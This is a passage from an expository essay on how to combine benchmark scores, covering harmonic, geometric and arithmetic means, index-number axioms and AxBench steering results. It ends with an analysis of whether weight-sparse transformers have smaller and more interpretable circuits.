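Rankings of methods may be more reliable than individual ratings. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 responses, combined the ratings with the same harmonic mean, and found that the methods ranked in the same order as they did with the judge's ratings.

### Which average comes first

AxBench combines the three criteria within each response and then averages over responses. Averaging first can change which method ranks higher. Suppose method A's ratings for concept, instruction and fluency are 2, 2 and 0 on half of its responses and 2, 0 and 2 on the rest. Each response includes a 0, so its harmonic mean is 0, and A's final score is 0. But A's average ratings are 2, 1 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. Method B, which always gets 1, 1 and 1, scores 1 in either order, so it beats A under AxBench's method but loses if the ratings are averaged first.

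Averaging each rating across responses before taking the harmonic mean can never give a lower result than taking the harmonic mean for each response and then averaging. This is because uneven ratings lower a harmonic mean, and averaging first evens out imbalances in individual responses. The size of the gap depends on how the failures are distributed, which can't be determined from the three average ratings.

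*MaxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reports average ratings next to the AxBench score for models steered towards broad concepts such as animals or countries, which makes the gap visible. The table shows three of its results for the small model Gemma-3-1B, with the last column calculated from the average ratings. The embedding baseline takes its directions from the model's representations of single words without context.

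| Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | AxBench score | Harmonic mean of the three averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.67 | 1.65 | 2.00 | **0.61** | 1.15 |
| Embedding baseline | 0.85 | 1.48 | 1.65 | 0.60 | **1.22** |
| Difference in means | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.33 | 0.41 | 0.99 |

Prompting and the embedding baseline are practically tied on the AxBench score, so we can learn little about the methods from their change of order. The scores themselves change much more. A reader who calculated the harmonic mean from the average ratings would think the difference-in-means method did more than twice as well as it did on individual responses.

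Appapogu and colleagues also add a fourth term, diversity, which measures how many different animals or countries appear across a method's responses. With it, difference in means rises from 0.41 to 1.04 and overtakes prompting, which rises from 0.61 to 0.98. The extra term can't alone explain the rise for difference in means, because adding a fourth rating to a response increases its harmonic mean by less than a third, which would leave the score below 0.55. Diversity is measured over a set of responses, so the four terms have to be averaged over responses before they are combined, and a zero on one rating no longer makes a response's score zero.

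A combined score can include diversity and keep the veto. In a harmonic mean that gives the AxBench score three times the weight of diversity, prompting gets 0.66 and difference in means gets 0.50, so prompting stays ahead. Someone who will read one response and act on it has good reason to prefer combining the ratings within each response before averaging across responses, because fluency in one response doesn't make up for nonsense in another. Average ratings for each criterion are more useful to a researcher who wants to know which criterion a method tends to fail.

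### A better result for SAEs

*Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, states in its full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Its best SAE results on AxBench's scale roughly match the score that Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, but are still below prompting. The scoring rule is the same harmonic mean, so the improvement comes from the choice of latents, labels and concepts.

AxBench took its labels from Neuronpedia, a website where language models have described SAE latents. *Steering LLMs?* instead starts from posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users have tagged with topics such as baseball. It measures how well each latent's activity predicts each tag, and keeps the 50 best pairs that also pass a check of the latent's effect on the model's output. Randomly chosen latents with their Neuronpedia labels did about as poorly as in AxBench. The selected latents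 did better than the random ones even with their own Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain comes from selection alone.

The paper also chooses a steering strength for each latent. This explains little, because Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept in AxBench, although the paper describes AxBench as using one strength for all latents.

The comparison with LoRA is indirect because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE scores come from concepts that the procedure selected because an SAE latent matched them well. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, possibly because their labels are simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. The result still shows that AxBench's low SAE score depended heavily on which latents and labels it used. On the concept rating alone, the chosen latents scored nearly as high as prompting, so the remaining gap comes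 mainly from fluency and instruction following.

### More criteria, kept apart

Some later studies don't use a harmonic mean but still limit how far one criterion can make up for another. For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues report the strongest expression of the concept that a method reaches while fluency and adherence to the prompt both stay above 85%. Results below either cut-off don't count, however strongly they express the concept, and extra fluency above 85% doesn't raise the score. The cut-off is as much a choice as the label 0 was, but the researchers' method keeps its lead when they repeat the comparison with other cut-offs.

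Yang and colleagues test 23 methods on 15 metrics and plot the concept rating against eleven side effects, including losses in fluency, knowledge and mathematics, and changes in social bias and in the refusal of harmful requests. One recent method, A-PSR, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt on the model's activations. It beats prompting on AxBench's harmonic mean, but the plot shows that its stronger concept expression comes with larger side effects. No method that steers through activations had both a higher concept rating and fewer side effects overall than prompting.

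On 50 concepts with Gemma-2-2B, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.31 points over the unsteered model, while prompting raised it by 0.96. But A-PSR also lowered the instruction rating by 0.48 and fluency by 0.07, while prompting lowered them by 0.11 and 0.01. These changes add up to 0.76 for A-PSR and 0.84 for prompting, so an arithmetic mean of the three ratings would put prompting ahead on these concepts.

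The plot still combines the eleven side effects, which Yang and colleagues weight equally. To test that choice, they drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat prompting on both the concept rating and the combined side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, prompting was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws on both models. When the draws favoured weights concentrated on a few metrics, that figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

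## What do index-number axioms require of a combined score?

A price index compares the general level of prices in two periods, using goods whose prices are quoted in different units, such as bread by the loaf and petrol by the litre. If a statistician averages these prices, the result depends on the units. Quoting petrol by the US gallon instead makes its price almost four times as large, so it counts for much more in the average, although drivers pay the same for their fuel.

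A benchmark has the same structure as a price index, with tasks in place of goods and entrants in place of periods. Economists have long chosen between index formulas by listing the properties a sensible index should have and checking which formulas have them. In the 1920s the American economist Irving Fisher tested more than a hundred formulas this way, and Wolfgang Eichhorn and Joachim Voeller later restated the tests as formal axioms.

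In an invented example, model P has circuits of 10 edges on task 1 and 1,000 on task 2, while model Q has circuits of 100 and 200. Q's circuit is ten times as large as P's on task 1 and a fifth as large on task 2. The table shows four ways to combine these results.

| Rule | Q relative to P | P relative to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of arithmetic means | 0.30 | 3.37 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 5.10 | 2.55 |
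| Harmonic mean of the ratios | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 1.41 | 0.71 |

By the arithmetic mean of the ratios, each model appears to have larger circuits than the other. Q's circuits are on average 5.1 times the size of P's, and P's are on average 2.55 times the size of Q's. By the harmonic mean of the ratios, each model appears to have smaller circuits than the other. Under each of the remaining two rules, the ranking is the same whichever model is the base, but Q has the smaller circuits by the arithmetic mean of the sizes and P has the smaller circuits by the geometric mean.

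### The axioms

Let a and b be two entrants with positive scores a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ, and let I(a, b) be the index of b relative to a. An index above 1 means b's scores are higher overall.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Entrants with the same scores get an index of 1 | I(a, a) = 1 |
| Monotonicity | Raising any of b's scores raises the index | I(a, b′) > I(a, b) if b′ is at least b on every task and higher on one |
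| Symmetry | The order of the tasks doesn't matter | I(πa, πb) = I(a, b) for any reordering π |
| Homogeneity | Multiplying all of b's scores by λ multiplies the index by λ | I(a, λb) = λ I(a, b) |
| Invariance to units | Changing the unit of any task, for both entrants, changes nothing | I(ua, ub) = I(a, b), where u multiplies task i by uᵢ > 0 |
| Base reversal | Swapping the entrants gives the reciprocal | I(b, a) = 1 / I(a, b) |
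| Circularity | Going through a third entrant gives the same result as comparing directly | I(a, b) × I(b, c) = I(a, c) |

All four rules in the example satisfy the first four axioms, but only the geometric mean satisfies all seven. The ratio of arithmetic means fails invariance to units. Counting task 2 in blocks of ten edges changes P's scores to 10 and 100 and Q's to 100 and 20. Q's total is then 120 against P's 110, and the index rises from 0.30 to 1.09. The arithmetic and harmonic means of the ratios satisfy invariance to units but fail base reversal. They therefore also fail circularity, since base reversal is the special case in which the third entrant is the same as the first.

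Ecologists have borrowed these tests to check measures of wildlife decline, with species in place of goods. Van Strien, Soldaat and Gregory (2012), in *Desirable mathematical properties of indicators for biodiversity change*, applied them to ten indicators. Some popular ones failed badly, including the Shannon index, a standard measure of diversity, which doesn't change when every species loses half its population. If one species doubles and another halves, the arithmetic mean of their population indices rises from 100 to 125, while the geometric mean stays at 100. The arithmetic mean also depends on which year serves as the base. Van Strien and colleagues found that the geometric mean had the best mathematical properties of the ten, with one serious weakness when species appear or vanish.

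Circularity matters once there are more than two entrants. In the World Bank's programme for comparing price levels, which covered 177 countries in 2011, circularity requires a direct comparison of India with Japan to agree with one made through China. Hajargasht and Rao (2018), in *Multilateral Index Number Systems for International Price Comparisons*, describe systems that achieve this with arithmetic, geometric or harmonic means. These systems give each country a single price level and compare countries by dividing one level by another, which makes the comparisons consistent. But each level depends on data from all the countries, so adding a country can change the comparison between two others. In a benchmark built this way, a new entrant could likewise change the comparison between two existing ones.

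### Why separate units lead to the geometric mean

Suppose a researcher wants only to rank models from smaller circuits to larger ones. The ranking should be complete and consistent, treat all tasks alike, and put a model ahead if its circuits are smaller on every task. It should also stay the same when someone changes the unit used for any one task. These requirements are enough to decide between P and Q.

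Because the order treats tasks alike, a model with circuits of 1 and 10 edges ties with one whose circuits have 10 and 1. If the units change so that scores on task 1 become 10 times as large and scores on task 2 become 100 times as large, the tie must still hold. P, with 10 and 1,000 edges, therefore ties with a model that has 100 edges on both tasks. By the same argument, Q ties with a model that has about 141 edges on both. Since 100 is smaller than 141 on both tasks, P must rank ahead of Q.

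The numbers 100 and 141 are the geometric means of P's and Q's scores. Each such step moves a factor from one task to another without changing the product of the scores. With n tasks, n − 1 steps bring every score to the nth root of the product.

If the tasks may have different weights, the argument needs continuity, which means that tiny changes in the scores can't make the combined result jump. Without it, a researcher could rank models by task 1 alone and use task 2 only to break ties, and no change of units would upset that order. *Determining merged relative scores* (1990) assumes continuity but not symmetry. If a continuous rule's strict order survives every separate rescaling of positive scores, the rule must order entrants by a product of powers,

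x₁^c₁ × x₂^c₂ × … × xₙ^cₙ,

or by a strictly monotonic function of it. Symmetry makes all the exponents equal, which gives the order of the geometric mean. Unequal exponents are weights, and unlike the hidden weights in an arithmetic mean, they don't change with the units.

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, studied the same problem for measures of pollution. According to Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, they assume that there is an ordering of all possible lists of scores, that it is continuous and monotonic, and that no admissible transformation of the scores changes it. Which rules for combining scores satisfy these assumptions depends on which transformations are admissible.

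| What anyone may change | Rules whose order survives |
|---|---|
| The unit of each task separately, with a fixed zero | Weighted geometric means |
| One unit for all tasks together, with a fixed zero | Many rules, including all three means |
| The zero point of each task separately, and one shared unit | Weighted arithmetic means |
| The unit and zero point of each task separately | Ranking by a single task |

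Even ranking by a single task fails in the last row if an improvement on any task must improve the overall result. Welsch adds that the same problem arises when only some of the measures have a true zero. For example, some water quality indices combine temperature with pollutant amounts, and no such combination is meaningful if each unit can change separately.

In Dutch pollution data from 1980 and 1985, the choice of units determines whether the arithmetic mean rises or falls. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons, so the arithmetic mean of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255. Phosphorus and nitrogen both over-fertilise water, and a kiloton of phosphorus does about as much damage as ten of nitrogen, so one could equally report the phosphorus figures as the equivalent of 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen. The arithmetic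 mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls by about 1.8% with either unit.

Other researchers reached the geometric mean from different assumptions. *On the possible merging functions* (1989), by the mathematicians János Aczél and Fred Roberts, studies how to merge several people's numerical judgements into one. It combines conditions on scale type with symmetry, homogeneity and "agreement", meaning that if everyone gives the same number, the result is that number. The arithmetic mean is the only solution in many of the cases they study, and the geometric mean is the only solution in even more.

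Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for computer benchmarks whose results are ratios to a reference machine. They assumed agreement, symmetry, and that multiplying two lists term by term multiplies their averages. Multiplying the ratios of Q to P, (10, 0.2), by the same list reversed gives (2, 2), whose average is 2 by agreement. The list and its reverse have the same average by symmetry, so each average must be √2, or about 1.41.

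Base reversal is a weaker requirement than circularity, and it is enough to force the geometric mean only when there are two tasks. Mallahi-Karai and Safari (2018) prove this for exchange rates in *Future Exchange Rates and Siegel's Paradox*, where a buyer of euros and a buyer of dollars can't both use the arithmetic mean of the possible future rates. Let f(r, s) be the average of two ratios. Homogeneity gives f(r, s) = rs × f(1/s, 1/r). This equals rs / f(s, r) by base reversal, which equals rs / f(r, s) by symmetry. The square of the average is therefore rs, so the average is the geometric mean.

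With three or more ratios, the median also passes all three tests, but it can fail circularity. Suppose three models have circuits of the following sizes.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| C | 32 | 2 | 2 |

By median ratio, B's circuits are twice the size of A's and C's are twice the size of B's, yet C's are a quarter of the size of A's. Geometric means can't produce this contradiction because they give A, B and C one number each, here 8, 6.3 and 5.0. Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about rules that use only rankings, doesn't apply to the geometric mean, which also uses the ratios between scores.

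These arguments for the geometric mean work only if there is a reason to treat the tasks' units as separate. Edge counts don't provide one if an edge is the same kind of thing on both tasks. The axioms rule out the arithmetic mean only for someone who denies that the tasks share a unit or thinks the same proportional difference should count equally on every task.

### Zeros, negative values and tiny scores

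Like AxBench's harmonic mean, the geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. If lower scores are better, as with edge counts, a single zero therefore gives an entrant a perfect combined score. Researchers often replace zeros with a small number, but the result can depend heavily on which number they choose.

Van Strien and colleagues tested the effect of replacing a zero with 1. In their example, one species goes from 0 animals in the first year to 125 in the second, while two others halve. The geometric mean index rises from 100 to 315, even though most of the species decline steeply. Replacing the zero with 0.1 would make it 679. Using a fixed replacement also breaks invariance to units, because 1 edge and 1 block of ten edges are different amounts.

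Missing scores can cause similar trouble. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, recalculated the scores on several language-model leaderboards with geometric and harmonic means. One leaderboard had no human score for sentence retrieval, and the table lists 0.00001 instead. The published human geometric mean, 93.2, leaves that entry out. Including it would have given 1.7.

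Negative scores are worse, because they can make the geometric mean undefined or absurd. Shavrina and Malykh note that the Matthews correlation, a commonly used metric, can be negative. So can MIB's faithfulness score, if a circuit favours the wrong answer more than the fully disabled network does. Two faithfulness scores of −0.4 and −0.9 have a product of 0.36, so their geometric mean would be 0.6, a respectable average for two failures.

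A very small positive score can also decide a comparison. P leads Q by geometric mean because its circuit on task 1 has only 10 edges. With 20 edges, P and Q would tie. On task 2, P's circuit would have to grow by 1,000 edges to produce a tie. If the extraction method can easily miss or add ten edges, that error changes the geometric mean a lot on task 1 but very little on task 2.

### How far a strong score may offset a weak one

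Each mean also determines how much success on one task can make up for failure on another. Suppose an entrant scores 50 out of 100 on each of two tasks, and its score on task 1 then falls. The table shows the score it would need on task 2 to keep the same average.

| New score on task 1 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| 30 | 70 | 83.3 | Impossible (150) |
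| 25 | 75 | 100 | Impossible |
| 10 | 90 | Impossible (250) | Impossible |

With an arithmetic mean of two task scores, a one-point gain on one task always offsets a one-point loss on the other, whereas with a geometric mean, the gain needed to offset a point lost on the weaker task grows as the weaker score falls. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite if one score can always replace another at a fixed rate, and zero if it can't replace it at all. The elasticity is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and ½ for the harmonic mean.

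The three means belong to one family. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *What Does the "Mean" Really Mean?*, explain a theorem that Kolmogorov and Nagumo proved independently in 1930. It covers any continuous, increasing and symmetric average that satisfies agreement and doesn't change when someone replaces a group of the values by their own average. Every such average has the form

f⁻¹( [f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)] / n )

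for some continuous, strictly increasing function f. Setting f(x) = x gives the arithmetic mean, f(x) = ln x the geometric mean and f(x) = −1/x the harmonic mean. The function f is a scale on which equal steps count equally, whichever task they come from. The theorem doesn't say which f to use, so a benchmark's designers have to decide whether a gain from 10 to 20 should count as much as one from 80 to 90, which is the same difference, or one from 40 to 80, which is the same ratio.

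Welsch calls the geometric mean relatively "prudent" because it limits how far one good result can hide a bad one. That is true when higher scores are better, but the reverse is true when lower scores are better, as with pollution or circuit size. Under the arithmetic mean, removing all 10 edges from P's small circuit would offset only 10 extra edges in the large one. Under the geometric mean, halving the small circuit to 5 edges offsets the large one growing from 1,000 to 2,000. The geometric mean of edge counts is therefore not a cautious choice for a researcher who worries that one circuit might be too large for anyone to understand.

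In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, from an arithmetic mean to a geometric one. The index is the best-known use of the geometric mean in public policy, and that use led to a dispute over these trade-offs. *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) lists the usual reasons for such a change: the ranking is more robust to rescaling, the components no longer replace each other at a fixed rate, and uneven achievement lowers the result.

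The economist Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the new formula put too little value on longer lives in poor countries. A poor country could rise in the index while its life expectancy fell, if its economy grew a little. Suppose a country scores 0.60 for health and 0.30 for income. Raising income to 0.31 makes up for a fall in health to about 0.58, so one point of income is worth almost two points of health. The arithmetic mean would trade them one for one. Ravallion argued that another formula could limit substitution without such trade-offs, and he didn't want to go back to the arithmetic mean. He also argued that the index's makers should state openly what trade-offs it implies.

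The index also shows the limits of invariance to units. Its makers subtract a minimum from each measure before combining them, and the minimum for life expectancy is 20 years. A life expectancy of 65 years is 1.3 times one of 50 years, but after the subtraction the health score is 1.5 times as high. The result therefore depends on the minimum chosen, just as a geometric mean of temperatures depends on the zero point.

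### When the total matters

An arithmetic mean of 505 edges over two tasks corresponds to a total of 1,010 edges to read, but a geometric mean of 100 edges doesn't correspond to any total. Computer scientists have argued about this since the 1980s. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) starts from the premise that the faster computer finishes the same work in less time, and its example has three computers running two programs.

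| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total, seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Geometric mean, seconds | 31.6 | 31.6 | 20.0 |

Computers 1 and 2 tie by geometric mean, although computer 2 finishes the two programs in about a ninth of the total time. Smith also took an example from Fleming and Wallace in which the geometric mean makes the slowest of three processors look the fastest. He accepted that the geometric mean gives consistent results whatever the reference machine, but called it "consistently wrong". He proposed adding up the times first and then comparing the totals with a reference machine, which avoids base reversal without a geometric mean.

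Researchers still disagree about which mean to use. A 2024 proposal was to replace geometric means of speed-ups with harmonic ones. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, replies that the proposal assumes someone will run the programs one after another. In SPEC, a standard suite of test programs, one program took 503 seconds on one machine and another took 113, but that doesn't make the longer one 4.5 times as important. Nematallah recommends the geometric mean if relative changes matter equally on every program. If absolute changes matter, the arithmetic mean suits measurements proportional to the quantity of interest, such as time, and the harmonic mean suits measurements inversely proportional to it, such as speed.

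The intended use of the score is a better guide for comparing circuits than any of the axioms alone. Someone who has to check every edge of both circuits should prefer Q, which has 300 edges in total, to P, which has 1,010. Someone who treats the two tasks as examples of many behaviours, and sees no reason to give more weight to those with large circuits, can reasonably compare ratios and prefer P.

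A total can also be meaningful without being useful. Roberts and colleagues give the example of early air pollution studies that added up the masses of different pollutants, with carbon monoxide making up over half of the total. When researchers weighted each pollutant by how harmful it was, carbon monoxide's share dropped to just over 2%. Adding up edges has the same weakness if some edges are much harder to understand than others.

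The choice of mean matters most when scores differ by large factors, as circuit sizes can. If the scores on two tasks are 1 and 2, their arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 1.5, 1.41 and 1.33. If the scores are 1 and 1,000, the means are 500.5, 31.6 and 2.0. Accuracies between 65% and 100% differ much less, so using a different mean rarely changes the resulting ranking by much.

Shavrina and Malykh report that people, who were third on the SuperGLUE leaderboard by arithmetic mean, come first by geometric mean, ahead of the language model DeBERTa. But their arithmetic means cover eight tasks, while their geometric means also include two diagnostic tests, so the new ranking may not be due to the choice of mean alone. Calculating both means on both sets of tasks separates the effects of the two changes.

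| Tasks | Mean | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Arithmetic | 89.8 | **90.3** |
| Eight | Geometric | 89.1 | **89.9** |
| Ten | Arithmetic | **89.4** | 88.3 |
| Ten | Geometric | **88.7** | 87.6 |

DeBERTa scores higher than people on the eight tasks, but people score higher once the two diagnostic tests are added. Both results hold under either mean, so the added tests reversed the order, not the use of the geometric mean.

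## Are weight-sparse transformers more interpretable on average?

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported the sixteenfold gap in circuit size between weight-sparse and dense transformers. They compared models that predict Python code equally well, and measured interpretability mainly by the geometric mean number of edges in a model's circuits. The meaning of the gap depends on the choice of that mean and on whether an edge is the same thing in both kinds of model.

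### Training and pruning

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After each training step, the researchers keep only the largest weights in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. They start with a dense model and reduce the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few channels, the shared numbers that pass information between layers.

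The team wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because ".add" can follow a set and "+=" can follow a string. In another, it has to use the first word of a loop to tell whether "in" or a colon comes next.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers give every node an on/off switch and train the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A node that is off stays at its average activation. They adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. A model that gave each continuation 50% would have a loss of 0.69. The search is sensitive to its settings, so they retune it for every combination of model and task, with 256 runs each. It can still miss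 the smallest circuit that reaches the target loss, so the size of the circuit it finds is only an upper bound.

Because sparsity makes models worse at predicting code, the researchers compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error. For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Longer training also improves prediction but generally makes the circuits larger.

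Models with equal pretraining loss can still need very different amounts of computation. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar capability. The researchers found it hard to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense models.

### The total and the typical ratio

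If an edge is the same kind of thing in both models, the arithmetic and geometric means both give meaningful comparisons, and the index-number axioms don't determine which one to use. The arithmetic mean reflects the total number of edges, while the ratio of geometric means is the typical factor by which a circuit shrinks from one model to the other. An invented pair of models shows how the two means can disagree.

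| Edges | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Total | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 160 | 320 | 640 | 4,000 | **5,120** | 602 |
| Sparse model | 10 | 20 | 40 | 6,000 | 6,070 | **83** |

By geometric mean, the sparse model's circuits are about seven times smaller. But reading all four circuits would mean going through 19% more edges in the sparse model. If its last circuit had 2,000 edges instead of 6,000, the sparse model's circuits would be smaller by both measures, 9.5 times by geometric mean and 2.5 times in total.

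Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the sizes of the dense and sparse circuits on task i, and let D and S be their totals. Then

D/S = (s₁/S) × (d₁/s₁) + … + (sₙ/S) × (dₙ/sₙ).

The ratio of totals is an average of the per-task ratios, weighted by the size of each task's sparse circuit. If sparsity helps least on tasks that need large circuits, those tasks lower the ratio of totals. Gao and colleagues report that concepts are less cleanly separated in their circuits for more complex tasks, but they don't report whether the size gap between dense and sparse circuits narrows on those tasks.

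The geometric mean suits the paper's claim that sparse training makes simple behaviours easier to isolate, because that claim is about the typical behaviour. For an auditor with a fixed list of behaviours to check, even the total number of edges across circuits can overstate the work, because it counts a shared edge once per circuit and the auditor has to understand that edge only once.

### What the published numbers allow

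The paper describes all 20 tasks but gives no circuit sizes by task for either model, so a reader can't calculate the ratio of totals. The caption to the main comparison gives sizes "averaged across tasks" without specifying which kind of mean, but the methods section identifies it as the geometric mean. The researchers also warn that they ran many experiments with slightly different settings, which makes numbers from different plots hard to compare.

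Someone could fill part of this gap with OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the software released with the paper, which stores circuits by model and task and includes three dense models. But the finished circuits promised in the paper are only for the sparse models, so a recalculation may require pruning a dense model again.

If 16 is the ratio of geometric means over all 20 tasks, it does limit how much any one task could matter. Leaving out a task on which the sparse circuit is r times smaller changes the ratio to

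(16²⁰ / r)^(1/19).

Removing a task with a thousandfold difference would lower the geometric mean from 16 to 12.9, and removing a task with no difference would raise it to 18.5. So no single task is likely to have produced the gap. A large group of tasks could have, since the geometric mean would also be 16 if ten tasks showed no difference and the other ten showed a 256-fold difference. The ratio of totals can depend mostly on a single task, because one large circuit can contain most of the edges.

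The paper also gives no rule for scoring a model that can't reach a loss of 0.15 on some task even with all its nodes switched on. This may not have happened in the main comparison, but the sparsest models predict code worst and could fail a hard task. Dropping that task would make the model look more interpretable, because only its circuits for easier tasks would be averaged. Counting the failed task as a very large circuit instead would raise the arithmetic mean far more than the geometric mean. Suppose a model has circuits of 100 edges on 19 tasks and fails the 20th, which the researchers count as a million edges. The geometric mean rises from 100 to 158, and the arithmetic mean from 100 to 50,095.

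### Is an edge the same unit in both models?

Edge count is formally the same measure in both models, since an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. But the search removes nodes, not edges, so every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes is counted. Suppose a circuit keeps ten channels and ten neurons that read from them. In a dense model, these 20 nodes have 100 edges, however weak some of them are. If only one in ten of the weights is nonzero, the same nodes have ten edges. In a comment in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the team accepts that sparse weights imply sparse circuits if neurons and channels count as the model's features. Gao and colleagues write that pruning edges directly would be better.

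In vision models, this effect can account for the whole difference. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, retrained it to recover accuracy, and extracted circuits for 100 kinds of object. These circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense model's, roughly as expected from removing weights throughout the model. But the dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of all nodes on average, and the pruned models' circuits contained 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more.

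Zhang suggests that one reason for the different results is that Gao and colleagues' models are sparse during training, so training can organise their computation around the few connections they have. A replication by Drori (2026), *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, partly supports this explanation. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of edges. On two tasks about choosing the right pronoun, the sparse models had smaller circuits. On a third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. The sparse models' advantage therefore isn't just a result of counting weights, but it varies between tasks.

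Circuit sizes also depend heavily on how researchers switch nodes off. Drori set nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave much smaller circuits. The simpler pronoun task needed around 10 nodes with zeros, and Drori estimates it would have needed about 100 with averages. That difference is almost as large as the gap between sparse and dense models in the OpenAI study.

Some extraction settings may favour one kind of model. Switching nodes off shrinks the activations, and the model's normalisation layers then amplify what remains, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Zhang found that pruned models can appear to have smaller circuits than dense ones unless the extraction limits this amplification. Gao and colleagues' models also have normalisation layers, and their description of the method doesn't mention such a limit.

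Edge counts can also change when someone rewrites a model without changing what it computes. For example, 100 inputs and 100 outputs with a weight between every pair have 10,000 edges. If the weight matrix is the product of one column and one row, a single new unit that connects to every input and every output can compute the same outputs with 200 edges. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this approximately in real models by replacing a dense weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits needed fewer edges than those from other replacement methods that preserved the model's predictions equally well. The size of a dense model's circuit therefore depends partly on how the model is described. The sixteenfold gap holds when the dense model is described in terms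 of its original neurons, and a better description might narrow it.

### What circuit size leaves out

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability" and write that compact circuits don't fully capture what people mean by the word. But the main chart in OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), uses circuit size as its only measure of interpretability.

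To check that small circuits can be understood, the researchers studied three by hand, spending about a day on each. They had picked tasks whose circuits looked simple. One circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal. The full model did fail to close such long nested lists correctly, as did dense models of similar capability. A successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than an edge count, but the researchers did not study a dense model's circuit in the same way.

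How simple the hand-studied circuits look also depends on which edges someone counts. The bracket circuit has 4 edges and the string-closing circuit has 9, but the main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, while those of the string-closing circuit have 41. A reader who didn't know the task in advance would have to sort through all of these, which the researchers expect to be feasible only for the string-closing circuit.

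Another measure in the same paper favored less sparse models. The researchers replaced each node's activation with one of two values to test whether "on" and "off" are enough to describe it. The results were noisy, but at a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights were generally less affected by the replacement. Sparser models thus had smaller circuits, but their nodes tended to be harder to describe as on or off. An average of both measures would depend on how much each one counted.

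Low loss also doesn't guarantee that a circuit reflects what the full model does. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95% of the time.

### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used a measure that needs no tasks or circuits. They applied it to one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. They sampled nonzero weights, set each one to zero separately, and found where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each meant to pick out such places, for example every number or every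 "import".

To test a program, they restored the weight only where the program applied, which brought back a share R of the weight's effect, and then only where it didn't, which brought back a share V. The program's score is the smaller of R and 1 − V, so to score well, a program has to include the places where the weight matters and leave out the rest. A weight counts as interpretable if its best program scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The strictest version requires the average score over ten new samples of text to pass reliably.

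| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

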